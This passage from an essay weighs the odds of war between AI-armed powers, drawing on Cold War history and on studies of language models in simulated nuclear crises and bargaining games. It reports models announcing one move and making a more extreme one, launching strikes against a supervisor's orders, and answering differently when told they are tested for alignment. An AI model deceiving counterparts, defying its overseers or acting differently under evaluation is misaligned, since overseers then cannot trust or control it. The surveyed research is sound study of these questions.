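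Lebow finds no support in the historical record for rationalist theories of war, including the bargaining model, so if he is right, optimists can't rely on that model. His account could still support their conclusion, because an AI that cared nothing for rank would lack the most common motive for past wars. But an AI trained on human writing might have absorbed that motive, along with the more recent idea that war is stupid, since it would have read centuries of praise for conquerors as well as Mueller.

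People also learned restraint through experience. Spagat and colleagues link the change around 1950 to the Korean War. North Korea, and then the United States and its allies, tried to take the whole peninsula. Both failed with heavy losses, and the war came close to going nuclear. Before Korea, American planners had given little thought to fighting a limited war. Afterwards, many in Washington who had thought a nuclear war winnable came to accept coexistence.

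AI powers might need to learn a lesson like that of the Korean War, from a war bad enough to frighten them but small enough to survive. The lesson of Korea stayed useful for decades because the main weapons changed slowly. AI changes within months, so a balance of power could disappear just as rivals learned to live with it.

Uncertainty about what caused the decline greatly changes the forecast. Suppose the yearly risk of great-power war definitely fell to 0.2 percent after 1945. If the causes last, the chance of such a war over the next century is about 18 percent. If there is an even chance that AI removes those causes and the yearly risk returns to 2 percent, the chance of war over the century is about 52 percent.

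### Russell's failed forecast

In 1951 Russell predicted that the century would end in extinction, collapse or world government, a well-known version of the argument that only a single ruler can bring peace. None of these happened, which counts against that argument. If his qualifier "barring something unforeseeable" meant he was 90 percent confident, he gave the actual outcome a probability of only 10 percent, a fifth of what a forecaster who was 50 percent confident would have given it. The evidence is slightly weaker than this comparison suggests, because nobody would have been left to observe an extinction.

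Russell's reasoning was wrong, as well as his deadline. He had expected the quarrel with the Soviet Union to end in atomic war once the Soviets had a considerable store of bombs, but they had tens of thousands by the 1980s and no atomic war had followed. The rivals also managed some arms control with no authority above them. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's weapons and so gave each a reason not to strike first. This agreement was one reason missile defences stayed weak, although Russell's defenders attribute the peace to slow progress in weapons. The treaty lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

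Others think Russell was partly right, because by the 1990s the United States had no equal. The Uppsala researchers write that the record number of conflicts in 2025 supports those who see an end to the "Pax Americana", the order that America built and led. If they are right, a dominant power helps keep the peace. But by 1989, as the Cold War was ending, the great powers had not fought one another directly on a large scale for 36 years, since the Korean War, and for most of that time two rival blocs faced each other. Therése Pettersson, one of the researchers, also told NPR that the data can't establish a direct link between particular American policies and the rise in conflict.

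The forecast's failure is much weaker evidence about the very long run. If the risk of a great-power war had been 1 percent a year from 1951 to 2000, there would have been a 61 percent chance of no such war, so Russell would probably have been wrong anyway. At the same risk, a war would be more likely than not over the following century. Pessimists claim that rivalry between AI powers must eventually end in war or in a single ruler, and 80 years of peace can't refute a claim about centuries.

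The forecast could have been dangerous if governments had believed it. In the late 1940s, while only the United States had the bomb, Russell suggested that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. If Western governments had made the threat and the Soviet Union had refused, the West might have started the war Russell feared. A government that thinks AI powers cannot coexist has the same reason to attack while it is ahead.

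## How AI models behave in simulated crises and bargaining games

AI powers may behave differently from the people in the historical record, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states to see whether they settle or escalate. The models have often escalated, but in most of these games they had little to gain by settling.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move and announced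 its own intentions, which it could lie about.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. Gemini once chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents built into the game made its moves more extreme. Opponents de-escalated after a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight actions that gave ground, even the symbolic concession.

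Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a side that gave ground moved closer to defeat. Fighting wore down both armies, but only territory decided the result, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. Unlike the two sides in Fearon's model, the players had nothing to save by settling, so their failure to concede is little evidence of whether these models would accept a deal that left both sides better off.

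Some scenarios also included conditions under which theory predicts war. In one, whoever held more territory after 15 turns won an entire mining concession, which made the stake indivisible. In another, both leaders were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate.

Two scenarios cast one state as a rising power and the other as a declining one. In all of these games the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. But each state's forces stayed the same whichever side the prompt described as rising, and the prompts warned the declining side that backing down would invite challenges around the world. Claude, playing a rising power, justified its boldness by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". These games show that models readily adopt the logic of preventive war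 when a prompt supplies it, but they are weak evidence that a model would reach the same conclusion from the facts.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and only two of six with one. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would all have fallen in its deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. However, Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

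While the stakes were low, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 percent of the time. Once it was threatening or using nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. This is the weakness Leskelä saw in relying on reputation. GPT-5.2 similarly surprised its opponent in one game, showing restraint for 18 turns and then choosing multiple nuclear strikes. Payne leaves open whether it had planned this or reacted to the deadline.

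Similar models may predict each other well, but that doesn't make them peaceful. Playing against a copy of itself helped GPT-5.2 keep the peace, but it didn't help Claude. Two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without escalating past an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, although one of them slowly lost territory. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh.

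### A third player, a last round and a way to talk

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game to test ideas from international relations. In each round, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The outcomes rank as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent does best when it attacks an opponent that does nothing and worst when it does nothing and is attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of each of four versions, for a total of 320 games.

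| Version of the game | Games ending in war, out of 80 | Wars with one attacker | Wars with several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents who can exchange messages | 34 | 27 | 7 |

Adding a third agent made war more common, partly because there was one more agent that could attack. But each agent was also more likely to attack. In the three-player games, 62 percent of agents attacked, compared with 49 percent in the two-player games.

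Telling the agents that there would be exactly ten rounds led to war every time, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. Many agents reasoned backwards from round ten, when there is no future cooperation to protect and so both sides should attack. That leaves nothing to protect in round nine, and so on back to the start. A foreseeable last trade would similarly threaten the peace Salib and Goldstein describe.

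Letting agents exchange messages reduced the number of wars by a third, even though promises weren't binding. The entire drop was in wars where both sides attacked, which fell from 27 to 7. Attacks by one side on a peaceful opponent were as common as without messages. Messages therefore helped agents that attacked out of fear of each other, but they didn't protect a trusting agent from one that wanted to exploit it. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that whoever wanted to end the peace should announce it a round ahead. In another, a GPT-5 agent replied "I'm attacking now" to an offer of cooperation.

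Rates of war differed more between models than between versions of the game. GPT-5 went to war in 96 percent of its games and Claude Sonnet in 33 percent. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player game, but it went to war in 6 of 20 games with a third agent and in all 20 games with a known last round.

Chupilkin also read the reasoning that agents wrote for themselves. Arguments that worked backwards from the last round made up 1 percent of entries in the basic game and 27 percent when agents knew the game's length. Arguments about striking first or avoiding the worst outcome rose from 28 to 34 percent when there was a third agent. These shifts fit the agents' behaviour, but the prompt asked for the action before the reasoning, so some of the reasoning may justify a choice the model had already made.

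### Deciding to invade

Chupilkin's earlier study, *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. It used five scenarios resembling recent wars, each with 128 versions that varied seven facts, such as expected deaths and the chance of a quick victory. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers.

Willingness to invade averaged 35. A high chance of victory added 23 points and strong support at home added 26, while each kind of cost subtracted between about 5 and 10. A closing window of opportunity made little difference in most of the stories, although it mattered more for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The average ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the choice of model mattered more than any single fact in the stories. These models are now old. The study also offered no alternative to war except doing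 nothing, so a model could not choose to threaten invasion to get a better deal.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) let models make deals. Eight models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over who should control Greenland. In each of five rounds, a player could take actions such as making an offer, appealing to an institution, applying economic pressure, making a military threat, or conceding.

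Adl and Williams report 3,604 games, but many were mock runs, in which a program stood in for the models. They classify 1,160 of the 3,615 files in their archive as mock runs and another 270 as uncertain. Their main tests use the 2,572 English-language games, 317 of which are mock runs.

In those English games, escalating moves made up 10.7 percent of the total under a neutral prompt, 28.6 percent under a prompt that stressed possible American coercion, and 10.9 percent under one that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. All eight models escalated more under the coercion prompt, though Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. Casting Russia as a spoiler reduced escalation, the opposite of what Adl and Williams had predicted.

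Their most hopeful result is much weaker. They found 58 games in which the United States won a concession without applying pressure, and described a five-move "playbook" that DeepSeek V3.2 used in 32 of them. But 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Chinese, and none of the games in those languages is confirmed to have used a real model, so at least 23 of DeepSeek's 32 successes are unconfirmed. In English, peaceful acquisition happened in 9 of 2,037 games. That rate is also a poor measure of peace, because a game in which everyone left Greenland alone would not count as a success.

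### Do models usually escalate?

Much of this work follows an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which language models made military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. Their options ranged from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first, and most of them occasionally took extreme violent or nuclear action, but peaceful actions were more common. The article also describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. If real systems did this, a state that meant to keep a treaty might be unable to make its own AI comply.

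Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data by asking single questions instead of running whole games. Eight models answered more than 9,500 versions of questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, five times each. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them in less than 2 percent of answers.

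This is far less violent than Payne's games, in which at least one side almost always used a nuclear weapon. The difference is partly due to what each study counts, since a game with many turns gives a model many chances to use one. The incentives also differ, because a model answering a single question doesn't lose territory by choosing restraint.

Models that showed restraint in a crisis weren't always willing to cooperate on arms control. Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis, but when the only options were to cooperate with an arms-control agreement or refuse, it and GLM refused about 70 percent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample with the option of proposing something else, 14 of 24 arms-control answers used that option, all to propose cooperation with conditions. The settlements described earlier are made up of such conditional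 promises, and a test that allows only yes or no can record a demand for better terms as a refusal.

### The same decision in different words

Models in these studies can give different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10 percent). Some of that difference may be good strategy, since weaker nuclear states have more reason to make nuclear threats.

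*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent 2026) tested nine models on the same scenarios in different languages. The models advised a nuclear-armed state whose rival had only conventional forces and could not retaliate after a nuclear strike. In one scenario, the state was certain to win without a nuclear strike, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40 percent of runs in English. It never did so in Japanese. When the English prompt also told Claude to write out its reasoning in English, the launch rate rose to 93 percent, but when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral duty and the loss of life, which the prompt never mentioned.

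GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's scenario, but in Payne's games it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, even when it was about to lose. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Touchent also told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. The models' willingness to launch in a game may therefore reflect how they play games as much as what they would do with real weapons.

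The opposite problem arises when a model is told that its values are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war in 32 situations. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average rating from 21 to 7 out of 100, and the rating fell for every model. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths were the most important for 12 models with it. This change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and public support, and they didn't clearly give more weight to civilian deaths.

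Inspectors examining a rival's AI would have the same difficulty. The result shows that models answer differently when a prompt tells them what kind of behaviour is being examined. It doesn't prove deception, as Chupilkin notes.

These games have no real casualties. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack anything like it. He also suggests that models may have learned from Cold War writing on strategy to treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If so, a model in a wargame may be continuing a familiar kind of text, and a newer model with different training could behave quite differently.

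Some comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. Chupilkin's four versions of the simple game differ in one feature at a time, and the effects are mostly in the same direction in all four models. That is reasonable evidence that messages help these models keep the peace and that a known last round makes them more likely to fight, but not of how often an AI that really controlled an army would attack.

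### Deals, markets and programs

Experiments in which AI agents bargain over money or goods bear more directly on whether AIs would settle. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study of consumer markets, agents for buyers and sellers negotiated purchases with each other. Users with a more powerful model could get a better deal, and some agents made mistakes that would have cost their users money. If the same held between states, a state with better AI could win a larger share of a settlement even if the AI didn't improve its chance of winning a war.

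A high deal rate isn't enough to show that an agent bargains well. In the running example, A expects 0.5 from war. An agent that accepted 0.45 on A's behalf would have reached a peaceful settlement, but A could have expected more from fighting and might later refuse to honour the deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) is designed to judge negotiating agents by more than their deal rate. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) uses a tournament in which language models compete under scarcity with other kinds of negotiators, such as programs that follow fixed rules.

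In repeated dilemmas, the partner matters a great deal. Payne describes an earlier tournament that he ran with Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 choices in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, with disastrous results for themselves. Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents. Adl and Williams cite a 2026 study by Tewolde and colleagues, who found that leading models tend to defect in many one-off dilemmas unless an institution supports cooperation.

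Programs that read one another could be such an institution. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested whether language models can write them. Each model submitted a program that received the opponent's source code before choosing its move, and the programs analysed this code and adjusted their strategy to it. Until recently, researchers had studied such games only in theory, using programs written by people.

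*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove the outcome of every pairing among eight such programs, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects. People wrote some of the proofs and an AI agent built on Claude models wrote others. Lean checks each proof, so a rival could rely on the result without trusting the AI that found it. Program equilibrium needs this kind of guarantee, but these programs are tiny, and nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large neural network would behave in a crisis.
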